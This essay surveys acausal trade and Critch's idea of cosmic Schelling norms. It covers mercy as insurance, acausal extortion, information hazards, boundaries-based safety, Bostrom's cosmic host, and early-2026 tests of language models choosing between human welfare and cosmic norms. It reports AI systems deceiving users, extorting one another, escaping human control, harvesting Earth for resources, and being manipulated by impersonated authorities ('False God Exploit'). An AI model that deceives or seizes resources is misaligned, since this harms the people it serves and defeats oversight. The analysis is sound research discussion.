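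Humans may be to a stronger civilisation what grass is to us, and a moral weight above zero would then give us little protection. Someone who thinks that grass has slight moral value will still build a house on it. Diminishing value would make things worse, because it would limit how much a stronger civilisation would give up for us, however many of us there were.

Another commenter asked what would stop a unified coalition of civilisations from treating humans as we treat oysters, mitochondria and coding agents. We don't think we are stealing from mitochondria, because we don't think they can own anything. A coalition with a strict norm against theft could see us the same way. Critch's framework gives a partial answer, since he thinks the cosmic population would consider it bad to irrevocably exclude a class of intelligent systems from the beings one might coordinate with. But this would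 protect only those the coalition recognises as intelligent.

### Mercy as insurance

One participant in the 2026 discussion put the pessimistic view as a question for Critch's matching game. The commenter asked whether it is good or bad to exclude sentient beings with no effective power from moral consideration and exploit them to any degree for your own ends, and thought the cosmic population would answer "good".

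Critch speculated that it would answer "bad", unless "no effective power" also meant that nobody powerful was willing to defend the powerless. He argued that sentient beings generally would like some kind of insurance in case they become powerless, so they would want a norm of mercy enough to say so, and would expect most others to do the same. He was "pretty sure" of this, though less confident than he was about stealing.

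As an illustration, suppose a norm of mercy makes a being 5 units worse off when it is strong, because it has to leave alone something it could have used, and 100 units better off when it is weak. If the being has probability p of ending up weak, the expected value of backing the norm is 100p − 5(1 − p).

| Chance of ending up weak | Expected saving | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
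| 10% | 10 | 4.5 | +5.5 |
| 4.8% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | −3.95 |

A being with a 10% chance of becoming weak should want the norm, but one with a 1% chance should not. Critch's argument therefore works only if most members of the population think they have a real chance of becoming weak.

The table's figures also hold only if everyone who backs the norm gets its protection. An ordinary insurer that has taken the premiums has to pay the claims, but here strong beings decide for themselves whether to spare a weak one, and its earlier generosity can't cause them to. Suppose its own mercy is only evidence about theirs, and raises the chance that they are merciful by g. Backing the norm then reduces its expected loss by 100pg. Even at a 10% chance of weakness, backing the norm is worthwhile only if g is more than 45 percentage points, which is a strong link to expect between beings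 who may think nothing like one another.

People insure themselves against illness because they know they could fall ill. They don't expect to become chickens, and they keep billions of chickens in conditions they would never accept for themselves. A superintelligence might be wary of stronger superintelligences but think it equally unlikely that it will end up like a human. In that case it might prefer a narrower norm that protects only beings able to reason about acausal society, which would leave humans out. It might give up only 0.5 instead of 5 by sparing those beings, since few of them are at its mercy, and it would still save the same 100 if it met something stronger. With a 1% chance of being the weaker party, it would reject the broad norm but gain from the narrow one.

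The best reply for Critch is that the strong may not be able to agree on where to draw the line between those the norms protect and those they don't. A civilisation that draws it just below itself must worry that stronger ones will draw it just above that civilisation. Mercy for all sentient beings needs no such line, and its simplicity would help it in a game where everyone is trying to choose the same norm. But the ability to model the acausal economy is a fairly natural place for a line, and the reader with the list of living things suggested drawing it there.

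Other LessWrong users have argued for mercy on the grounds that nobody can rule out meeting someone stronger. If everyone treats the weaker as they would like the stronger to treat them, everyone except the strongest is safer. A critic saw a possible paradox if all beings knew how they ranked. The strongest would stop showing mercy because it has nobody to fear. The second strongest could expect no mercy from the only being above it, so it would gain nothing from showing mercy and would stop too. The same reasoning would apply to the third, and so on down to the weakest.

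Uncertainty about rank stops this unravelling, and in a universe too large to survey, no civilisation can be sure that it ranks first. But a civilisation needs mercy only from stronger ones that could harm it. A weak civilisation that no other can reach has little to fear, apart from what others might persuade its own residents to do. The insurance argument therefore works best for civilisations that may one day meet, or for one that suspects it is living in somebody else's simulation. It is weaker for permanently isolated civilisations, which are the subject of acausal normalcy, because they have less to insure against.

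The commenter who had asked about powerless beings was not reassured, arguing that nobody powerful has come to make humans treat animals better, so beings without powerful defenders are probably common. Critch answered that somebody may be observing Earth already, perhaps from outside a simulation or a "vivarium", his word for an artificial world that doesn't imitate any other. They might judge how dangerous we are by how we treat sentient life here. If nobody is watching, our descendants may still meet aliens, and he expected them to hold our record against us.

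The commenter replied that observers who let all this happen don't care enough to intervene, and bear more responsibility for some of it than we do. The first powerful aliens we meet are likely to be unusually pragmatic and expansionist, since the others stay at home. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred expands until it occupies a thousand times as much territory as each of the others. The expanders then hold about 91% of all occupied territory, so a traveller who met any civilisation would probably meet an expander. The commenter saw no reason to expect such aliens to care about sentient life in general.

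Critch replied that mercy could still be the winning answer even if few civilisations practise it. He said he was not at all confident how many do, though he had some hope. A civilisation can say that mercy is good without losing anything, but it loses 5 by being merciful. His insurance argument may therefore explain why nearly everyone would name the norm, but we would be saved only if they followed it. Critch speculates that Earth should probably spend something on defending itself against invaders, but he hasn't worked out how much.

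### What the strong would have to ignore

A being that already knows it is strong has a p of zero, so it loses 5 by being merciful and gains nothing. Causal and evidential reasoners in this position will both refuse. The evidential reasoner's mercy may be evidence that other strong beings are merciful, but she no longer needs them to be. Only an updateless reasoner has a reason to accept, because she asks which policy she would have chosen before she knew how strong she was. She reasons the same way when she pays $100 after losing a coin toss that might have won her $10,000.

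It is uncertain whether powerful AIs would reason like this. Martín Soto (2024) argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that updatelessness involves a trade-off no one has found a way to avoid. If an updateless agent lets her actions depend on a new piece of information, she can respond better to her situation. If she doesn't, she keeps the benefits of coordinating with the versions of herself that might have learned something else. She has to make this choice separately for every piece of information, and there is no general rule for making it.

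Whether an AI accepts the norm of mercy depends on its prior, meaning the earlier beliefs by which it judges its policies. If it uses beliefs from before it knew anything about its own position, it may give itself a 10% chance of being weak and accept the norm as insurance. If it instead uses the beliefs it had when it first thought about the subject, it may already have known about its data centres and put the chance at 1%. It will then reject the norm, even if it is perfectly updateless.

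One of Soto's readers proposed a compromise in which agents ignore what they observe but use what they calculate. That handles the coin toss well. But an AI might calculate, without observing anything, that minds built the way it was built usually end up stronger than their neighbours. Under the compromise it could act on that conclusion, and the insurance would lose its appeal again.

Updateless agents may also fight. Soto uses the game of Chicken, in which each of two players can be aggressive or give way. With payoffs invented for illustration, the game looks like this:

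| | Other gives way | Other is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| She gives way | 6 each | 2 for her, 10 for the other |
| She is aggressive | 10 for her, 2 for the other | −50 each |

If she waits to see what the other player does and then responds sensibly, the other can exploit her by being aggressive first. She may therefore prefer to commit to aggression before learning anything. With these payoffs, an agent choosing without knowing the other's move should commit if she thinks the other is more than about 93% likely to give way. If two agents each start out 95% sure that the other will give way, both will commit and both will lose 50. Soto describes how even thinking about the other player can be a disadvantage, since she may learn something that makes her give way. This encourages each side to commit as early as possible, while knowing as little as possible.

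Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, disagreed with this description. He said an updateless agent has no reason to fear learning, because it responds to each new fact in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto accepted that and restated the problem. The past self still has to decide whether later actions should depend on what the agent learns, and agents with different priors will decide differently. They may then fail to coordinate, as two people with different ideas of fairness can fail to agree on a price.

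Superintelligences may not be clever enough to solve this problem. Soto points out that as AIs get better at finding agreements, they also get better at finding ways to take a little more than their share. He compares this to Go, where improving makes it easier for a player to beat a human but not a copy of itself. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will be highly updateless to the same degree, and will all reason from roughly the same position of ignorance, so that they could deal with every kind of mind, including humans. If he is right, the norm of mercy can't rely on strong beings reasoning as if they didn't know they were strong.

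### Threats from imagined minds

Reasoners who can offer benefits without contact might also make threats. In acausal extortion, an agent adopts a policy of doing harm if it predicts that somebody won't do what it wants. The target learns of the threat only by working out that such an agent might exist. The most famous example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who foresaw it but didn't help create it.

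Raemon's *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reprints Yudkowsky's 2014 explanation of why such extortion is unlikely to work on humans. By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or not helped, and punishing them would use resources without changing what they did, so a causal reasoner would never do it. Yudkowsky doesn't rely on this argument, because he rejects causal decision theory, and the theories that recommend cooperating with a twin might also recommend carrying out a threat. His other objection is that the best outcome for the AI is that people believe the threat and the AI never has to carry it out.

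Suppose the AI gains 100 when a target complies, loses 10 when it punishes one who doesn't, and gets 30% of targets to comply. If it punishes the other 70%, its average gain is 30 − 7 = 23. If it bluffs and the targets can't tell, its average gain is 30. So it will bluff, unless bluffing would lower compliance by more than 7 percentage points. Compliance would fall that much only if targets could examine the AI's reasoning in enough detail to tell whether it would carry out the punishment. Yudkowsky said that, as far as he knew, nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves a target even if they tried.

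A reader asked why a tiny effect on compliance wouldn't be enough. It could be, if the AI lost little by punishing. With a loss of 0.01 per punishment instead of 10, the AI would need a difference of only 0.007 percentage points. The argument then depends on humans being almost unable to tell a real threat from a bluff, which is plausible, since they would be trying to read a mind that doesn't exist yet. Raemon adds that modelling such a mind well enough to strike a specific deal with it would probably take a computer at least the size of a planet.

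Targets can also refuse on principle. If someone never gives in to such threats, anyone able to predict her can see that threatening her is pointless. One imagined AI may also demand what another would punish, just as unknown civilisations might or might not want an apple in a certain spot. Some worried readers reply that this symmetry fails, because an AI is more likely to want to exist than not to. That may be so, but it doesn't solve the problem of bluffing.

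This is much less reassuring about threats between AIs, which might understand one another very well. A commenter on Raemon's post agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values. Elsewhere, someone feared that unaligned AIs would compete with better-intentioned civilisations to manipulate vulnerable AIs. Someone replied that extortion probably takes less than 5% of the resources worth caring about and that trade might add around 10% to the value of our universe, though both figures are guesses. Soto's analysis gives some reason for concern, since an agent committed to carrying out its threats may face one committed to refusing, in which case the threat is carried out.

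Critch's account of norms makes extortion less central but doesn't rule it out. An extorter belongs to a large society, and most of its members would like a rule against extortion and could refuse to deal with extorters. A person wondering what distant minds might want therefore has more reason to think about what most of them would approve of than about what the nastiest one she can imagine would demand. But rules have violators, as Critch often says. And if reasoning can replace simulation, threats become easier to work out, just as trades and norms do. A reader who had been anxious about the subject for about ten months told Raemon that this part of *Acausal normalcy* had made the subject a bit scarier.

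Enforcing a norm can look like extortion too. Critch argues that humanity is less likely to be shut down by whoever may be running our world if it pays some attention to widely shared moral principles, so he too is appealing to what an unseen power might do to us. But the demands are very different. People have plenty of other reasons to be honest and not steal, so someone who followed these norms because of an observer who turned out not to exist would have lost very little, far less than she might have lost by rearranging her life to please a basilisk.

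### Is it safe to think about?

An information hazard is a truth that can do harm by becoming known. Critch opens *Acausal normalcy* by saying that he has thought a good deal about acausal trade, has proved some theorems relevant to it, and believes it involves no powerful information hazards that survive clear and careful reasoning. Because of that last qualification, his claim is consistent with the distress he acknowledges the subject has caused.

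A commenter asked whether Critch had discussed this claim with other researchers before publishing it, and whether they broadly agreed that open discussion does more good than harm. The commenter mentioned the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a group to take a harmful step because only its most optimistic member has to favour it. If publishing something would be harmful, and ten researchers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 65%. The commenter also wondered whether the prospect of status had biased Critch.

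Yudkowsky has been more guarded. He wrote his explanation somewhat reluctantly, and left out further obstacles to the basilisk in case somebody found a way around the ones he had listed. He thinks experts on a real information hazard shouldn't even explain why a particular version fails. But under that policy, frightened people can't tell whether experts are silent because an idea is weak or because it is dangerous. Critch at least gives them arguments to examine, although failing to find a hazard doesn't prove there isn't one.

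In the discussion of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch is more specific about which habits of thought are risky. One is locking oneself into a relationship with a particular alien mind that one has imagined or read about. Another is committing to a self-destructive behaviour or obsession for fear that the cosmos demands it. He thinks both would make a person less valuable to any broad coalition of minds, so there is little reason to expect such a coalition to want either habit. He argues that it is healthier to think about simple pro tanto norms, and to remember that one can notice a norm without obeying it. He doesn't claim that thinking is always free of risk, particularly for people who have been through a mental health crisis.

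Raemon's guidance is more practical. About once a month, a new user frightened of acausal extortion wrote to LessWrong, and explanations rarely settled the matter because the person came back with a special case that nobody had addressed. Raemon suggests that anyone distressed about the subject for more than a week should consider whether anxiety is driving their interest, rather than the interest causing the anxiety. Thinking about the danger further would presumably increase it if it were real, and the worry is mostly wasted if it isn't.

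For anyone still stuck, the post recommends sleep, exercise, company and perhaps a therapist. A commenter pointed out that a therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to treat anxiety about it. Raemon guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical attention plays a part in more than 30% of cases that last over a month. The post also includes a script for asking a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, preferably face to face. Raemon knows about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and mostly get on with their lives. But Raemon had never watched anyone go from very worried to not worried, and offered all of this advice as a first guess.

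## What the view implies for how AI should behave

Even if Critch is right about which norms isolated civilisations share, an advanced AI might never work them out, or might work them out and ignore them, just as a person can steal while knowing that nearly everyone condemns theft. Its makers would also have to decide whether they want it to follow them, since norms that suit civilisations in general could serve humans badly.

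### Finding the norms and keeping to them

Critch suspected in *Acausal normalcy* that AI would not automatically discover and obey the norms. Discovering them looks easier than obeying them. The case against stealing in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* has five short steps, which a language model can repeat after reading them. Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to be better than humans at working out what cosmic norms require and why anyone would comply.

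Whether an AI would obey such norms depends on its motives. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to comply if the reasons for doing so are prudential, because it would see that complying was in its interest. If the reasons are moral, it may comply only if it already cares about morality. Critch's 2026 argument about AI relies on the prudential reasons he gives for civilisations, mainly that keeping to widely recognised norms attracts partners. He compares this to the standard signals that two unfamiliar computers exchange to open a connection. For example, an AI that buys electricity from hundreds of suppliers will get better terms if they all expect it to pay. But this reason no longer applies if the AI is strong enough to seize the power stations, because it then doesn't need suppliers.

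The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* who worried about logarithmic spirals also thought the essay seemed to imply that a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that wants only to make paperclips, would be somewhat nice to humans if it followed acausal norms. The reviewer considered this possible but far from clear, since the norms might not protect humans. If they don't, the AI could follow them with its peers and still take the Earth apart for metal.

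Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against a related hope in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). He wrote that people often hear that agents using logical decision theories, the family that includes updateless choice, cooperate with their copies, and wrongly conclude that these agents are friendly. His example was a suggestion on Twitter that a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies on game-theoretic grounds.

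The two-button game shows why that inference fails. The player cooperates with her copy because she gets $2 that way instead of $1, whether or not she likes the copy. A paperclip maximiser that reasons as she does will leave humans a star only if it expects more paperclips from sparing the star than from using it. Humans at its mercy have nothing left to offer it. They could have bargained earlier by refusing to build any AI that wouldn't spare them later, but they would have needed to work out from its code how it would behave.

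The LessWrong user Noosphere89 disagreed with Soares. One possible reply to Soares is that somebody else might trade with the AI for our survival. Suppose a distant civilisation that is fond of humans would turn ten of its own stars into paperclips if it predicted that the AI had spared ours. Sparing our star is then worthwhile for the AI if doing so raises the chance of that trade by more than ten percentage points. Any decision theory that recommends cooperating with a twin can give some weight to this link between the AI's choice and the civilisation's prediction, so the AI doesn't need an exotic one. But the civilisation has to exist, predict well and care about us in particular, and no rival may offer more for the same star. The AI could also do the minimum that satisfies the civilisation, such as keeping a recording of humanity that it never plays. Soares's warning therefore still holds,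 because a trade that somebody might make is much weaker protection than a norm.

### Critch's answers about humans and AIs

If AI won't reliably adopt the norms by itself, people could try to build it so that it does. Critch lists seven questions that bear on this, and gives what he and some AI co-authors believe to be the cosmic Schelling answers:

| Conduct | Answer |
|---|---|
| AIs and humans treating each other with respect and kindness | Good |
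| Permanently shutting out a whole class of intelligent systems, such as humans or AIs, as possible partners | Bad |
| Being cautious at first about whom to cooperate with, so that visible trustworthiness earns a reward | Good |
| One civilisation or culture destroying another | Bad |
| AIs and humans building up their ability to coordinate despite different values | Good |
| Keeping resource boundaries stable and clear, and preferring bargaining and consent to seizure | Good |
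| Exploring together which moral norms are widely shared | Good |

Andrew Critch leaves the detailed arguments out of "Acausal normalcy" partly on purpose. The more easily other humans and AIs can derive the answers for themselves, the more confident he would be that our civilisation is well placed to discover shared norms.

Only permanent exclusion counts as bad under this wording, so a government could deny AI systems property or votes until someone can check whether they are trustworthy, and the answer about caution would support it. A permanent constitutional ban would be harder to defend. The demand for respect also applies to both humans and AI systems. A company that promises to preserve a model and then deletes it has upset an expectation it created, much as a thief upsets an owner's expectations. Since all the answers are pro tanto, a company could accept every one of them and still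 switch off a dangerous system, as long as it counted the harm to the system as a reason against doing so. Critch speculates, with less confidence than he has about killing, that it is also Schelling-good to acknowledge that AI systems might have experiences that matter morally.

These norms could be useful well before any contact with aliens. Critch mentions AI agents that represent different users and can't share all their data. Suppose two assistants are arranging a meeting, and neither may reveal its user's calendar. They can't negotiate every detail, but they can both adopt the procedure each expects the other to find obvious. Critch also argues that if humanity and AI both pay some attention to norms that work at every scale, they are less likely to end up in a mutually destructive conflict, and groups of humans are less likely to fight needless wars with AI weapons. He says that identifying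 these norms is not enough to secure a good future.

In a comment under the essay, Critch wrote that he suspects cosmic Schelling norms are easier to align AI with than arbitrary norms, "for better or for worse". He gave no argument and said the idea probably deserved its own essay.

He might be right, because a short rule with obvious uses takes few examples to teach, and an AI that later reflects on the rule will find grounds for keeping it. The "for worse" is plausible too. Developers might produce an AI that never lies or takes anything without permission, yet does not care whether anybody is happy.

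Researchers could test the conjecture by training one model to ask before using other people's files and another to follow an arbitrary rule, such as avoiding words beginning with B on Thursdays, with the same number of examples. They could then train both models on unrelated tasks and see which habit lasted longer. But the first habit would have a large advantage, because the model would already have been trained on millions of sentences about asking permission. If that habit lasted longer, the cause might be the norm's appeal to minds in general or just its popularity with human writers.

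### Boundaries as a definition of safety

In 2023 Chris Lakin and David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, applied Critch's work on boundaries more directly by proposing to define AI safety in terms of them. Posts from that spring that cite *Acausal normalcy* include *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* and *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*. "MVP" stands for minimum viable product, a software term for the simplest version of something good enough to use. A minimal morality is attractive because people would only have to specify what a machine must not do to them, not what makes a human life go well. They could then look after the rest themselves.

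If an AI were told to cure a cancer, a rule about boundaries would let it run laboratories, publish results and offer a drug to anyone who wanted it, but not test the drug on people who hadn't agreed or take over a hospital's computers to get more data. To enforce the rule automatically, its developers would need a description of the world detailed enough for a program to tell which plans breach someone's skin, home or network. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov remembers davidad having one of the most complete plans for dealing with the risk that AI destroys humanity, a plan that involved developing a formal model of the entire world.

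Even with such a model, it would be hard to decide how strict the rule should be. Smoke from one factory can enter a million people's lungs, and the owner can't ask them all for permission. If the rule forbids every unwelcome molecule, the AI can do almost nothing, but if it permits small intrusions, someone has to decide how small, and many small intrusions can together poison a city. The rule would also permit neglect, because an AI that did nothing during a famine would not have intruded on anyone's body or home.

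LessWrong users were still discussing how to formalise safety with boundaries in January 2024, but the theorem about them that Critch hoped for hasn't appeared. In 2026 davidad was still working on tools for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what its designers specified. But his optimism now came from what he believed language models had learned. Vendrov found this change strange and too little discussed.

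### Bostrom's good cosmic citizen

Critch's norms leave humans considerable room to put their own interests first. He distinguishes cosmic Schelling norms from terrestrial ones, which a population of Earthlings would converge on. He thinks beings across the cosmos would probably endorse such local variety as long as we show adequate respect for the basic norms. An AI could therefore devote itself to human welfare, provided it was honest and didn't rob or kill outsiders.

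Bostrom goes further, comparing the makers of a superintelligence to parents, who often have both moral and prudential reasons to raise their children as good citizens. He thinks that focusing only on the welfare of humans and other creatures on Earth may be objectionable and unwise, as selfishness is in a person. Insisting that our norms must prevail no matter what would be arrogant, like trampling on the customs of everyone around us. A good cosmic citizen would respect the cosmic host's norms, which would determine what share of the accessible resources humans could use for their own purposes.

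Bostrom thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence could understand cosmic norms and act on them here far more effectively than we can. As an extreme case, he imagines one so closely aligned with the host that it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. This would limit the host's losses but would not similarly protect humans, because the same AI might conclude that the host had a better use for the Earth.

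The host's interests could also differ from ours on alignment itself. Bostrom observes that human wants are fairly easy to satisfy, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. If AIs that escape human control tend to want ever more resources, the host has a reason to hope that we keep control. But if most of the host consists of escaped AIs that all want the same thing, it might prefer that we lose control too. The host might also be content with an AI that has modest wants, which could be technically easier to build than one that fully shares human wishes.

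Bostrom tentatively concludes that the host would dislike delays that make it significantly more likely that nobody ever builds superintelligence. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops voluntarily to check its safety measures, and the pause ends by itself once competitors catch up. In the other, opponents of AI persuade world leaders to ban the running of advanced models everywhere. Bostrom thinks the ban is more likely to become permanent, since public opinion may turn further against AI and the agencies that enforce the ban may grow. He doesn't claim to know whether a later superintelligence would have a better or worse character.

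Whether to delay building a superintelligence can depend on whose interests count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a superintelligence built today has a 50% chance of turning out well and would otherwise kill everyone. A delay would raise that chance to 55% if one is built, but would also create a 10% chance that nobody ever builds one. If the host gains only from a superintelligence that turns out well, the delay lowers its chance of gaining from 50% to 49.5%. Humans also survive if nobody builds one, so the delay raises their chance of survival from 50% to 59.5%. If the delay instead raised the chance of a built superintelligence turning out well to 70%, it would benefit both the host and humans. The host would also be more willing to wait if it stood to lose from a quarrelsome superintelligence, which Bostrom allows is possible.

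### Tests on language models

In early 2026 a researcher tried to measure whether language models would put a cosmic host's norms ahead of human interests, and whether written principles could make them do so. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (artificial superintelligence) reports the results.

The researcher started from a 37-clause constitution based on one that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Six simulated delegates then each proposed a change to every clause. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, they were a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School and a delegate for cosmic norms. A final step merged the 222 proposals into one document. The main tests used two versions, one written with 10% confidence that a cosmic host exists and the other with 90%.

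Each model received 30 scenarios that other language models had written, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. For each scenario, it had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the cosmic norms, whatever those might be. It did this first without a constitution and then with one in its prompt, usually three times.

With no constitution, Claude Opus 4.6 chose human welfare in 53% of cases, reducing suffering in 40% and cosmic norms in 7%. The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 favoured humans by about 20 percentage points more. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose to reduce suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms in 18% of cases, more often than the other models, but ranked them last in 66%.

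The constitution written with 90% confidence had little effect on Claude Opus 4.6, whose share of cosmic answers rose by 3 points. The share rose by 4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 became much less focused on humans, but most of its answers moved to reducing suffering. Gemini 3 Pro moved 17 points towards cosmic norms under the 90% version and 15 points away from them under the version written with 10% confidence.

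To find out what was moving the models, the researcher wrote another document with no mention of aliens, simulations or human welfare. It kept only the updateless idea of choosing a policy that would hold up across many possible agents. The share of cosmic answers rose further:

| Model | Change with the 90% constitution | Change with the updateless document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 points | +25 points |
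| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 points | +26 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 points | +20 points |

Talk of aliens can't be the whole explanation, at least for Gemini. But the updateless document also lacked the other constitution's strict priority on preventing severe suffering, and that priority made a large difference in some scenarios. In the Empathy Engine scenario, following the cosmic norms meant keeping a machine running while trillions of simulated beings suffered. Several models chose to keep it running when they had no constitution, but chose to stop the suffering after reading the 90% version.

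In a separate test on Newcomb's problem, Gemini 3 Pro gave evidential answers 29 points more often after reading the 90% constitution, compared with 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 points for GPT-5.1. This suggests that Gemini picked up some of the decision theory. OLMo Instruct gave more causal answers, although its share of cosmic choices had risen, so it may have been responding to the document's tone without following its reasoning.

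Each of the 30 scenarios is worth 3.3 points, so Claude Opus 4.6's shift amounts to only one scenario and Gemini 3 Pro's to about five. The researcher suggests repeating the test with a constitution of the same length and structure but subtly scrambled content. If that moved Gemini just as far, the decision theory would not be the cause. Training a model on a constitution could also have very different effects from putting one in its prompt.

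The researcher also had models debate Bostrom's paper. The researcher instructed one copy of Claude Opus 4.1 to be slightly more sympathetic to the cosmic host than the other, but that copy had essentially conceded after about two dozen turns. In a panel discussion, Gemini 3 Pro kept claiming that the 10% constitution expressed 90% confidence, even after the other models had quoted the text to it. Gemini also warned of what it called the "False God Exploit". An obvious way to attack an AI that defers to unseen powers is to impersonate one.

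The main weakness of the tests for Critch's purposes is that nobody told the models what the cosmic norms were, so the tests measured willingness to defer to unknown authorities. A model that always refuses to do that may still ask permission before entering someone's network, and Critch would probably prefer it to refuse when the authorities are unknown. None of the scenarios made the models choose between consent and human interests as such, so the results are very weak evidence of whether language models lean towards the norms he proposes.

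### Has a language model grasped what "good" means?

Davidad thinks language models have already got further than this. In *Dialogue* (2026), Alfour and davidad debated whether goodness is a natural abstraction, a concept that very different learners would all arrive at because of how the world is organised. Temperature is a plausible example. If goodness is another, minds that developed separately should form the same concept of it. This is a stronger claim than Critch's, which only requires civilisations to guess the same answer.

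According to davidad, leading models began to understand this concept between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, while earlier models only mirrored human values. He thinks the most efficient way for a model to become strategically capable is to learn almost all human concepts and correct them until they fit together better. In his view, models therefore gain moral understanding along with strategic skill, which makes alignment much easier than he believed from 2016 to 2023. He held that earlier view because programs such as the game-playing AlphaZero had great strategic ability but no morality.

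Gabriel Alfour, who wants the world to slow AI development, denied that any human or machine has discovered such a concept. He would expect such a discovery to help with practical questions, such as how to write better constitutions or handle extreme concentrations of power. In his experience, models give contradictory moral answers depending on how someone words the question, and they regularly lie to him. Davidad agreed that models often try to deceive their users. He compared them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam, and partly blamed the hostile instructions that many companies insert before the user's own.

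Much of davidad's evidence is hard for anyone else to examine. He doesn't think question-and-answer tests can detect whether a model understands goodness, but he believes people with more than a thousand hours of experience can judge a new model in about two hours. He regained his own confidence by talking to models about the subject, which he admitted should make some people very suspicious. Alfour argued that this much exposure changes the judge, who gradually absorbs the model's associations and tastes. He would give more weight to someone who had put models into many real moral situations and recorded how they behaved.

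Later in *Dialogue*, davidad cited research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in general. He took this as evidence that good behaviour could spread in the same way, which would also support Critch's conjecture. Alfour gave this evidence almost no weight. He said that if morality were like calculating integrals, whole classes of moral problems would by now have agreed solutions. Davidad replied that mathematicians formalised the integral many centuries after people had found the area of a circle. He predicted that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas would dissolve by 2032.

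Davidad favours letting AI capabilities keep growing, including the ability of AI systems to improve themselves, because he thinks they will converge on goodness as they do. In a January 2026 dialogue with Vals, he discussed his view that language models scaled up to superintelligence would be unlikely to kill everyone. Alfour thinks that a society of a million copies of Claude would still lie to him. One reader of davidad and Alfour's debate agreed with davidad that models are getting better at understanding goodness, but pointed out that a model may know what "good" means and not care, and that a group of well-intentioned models can still do harm together. Critch describes this gap between recognising a norm and adhering to it.

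Even if davidad is right about the models, they can't show that independent minds converge, because they were trained on human writing, which is full of arguments for honesty and against theft. Suppose such a model has a 99% chance of condemning theft whether most alien civilisations condemn it or none do. Its condemnation then gives us no information about aliens. Asking ten models doesn't help much, because they were trained on many of the same books.

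Where models disagree, the differences also tend to reflect their training. In the tests of cosmic norms, Claude models leaned towards human welfare and OpenAI's towards reducing suffering. Another reader of the debate suspected that models repeat whichever moral outlook dominates the relevant part of their training text. This reader said that, when answering in Russian, early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes repeated Russia's position on the war in Ukraine and moralised more about drug use. Alfour said more generally that a model can learn our understanding of goodness more easily than goodness itself.

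Better evidence would have to come from minds that hadn't learned their morals from humans. Researchers could train populations of simple agents in simulated worlds, without any human text, and see whether they learned to ask before taking one another's supplies. Agreement among the agents might still reflect human choices, since humans would have designed the worlds and decided what the agents needed to survive. But if the same habit appeared in many worlds with very different rules, including some where raiding worked well at first, it would be harder to attribute to human opinion.
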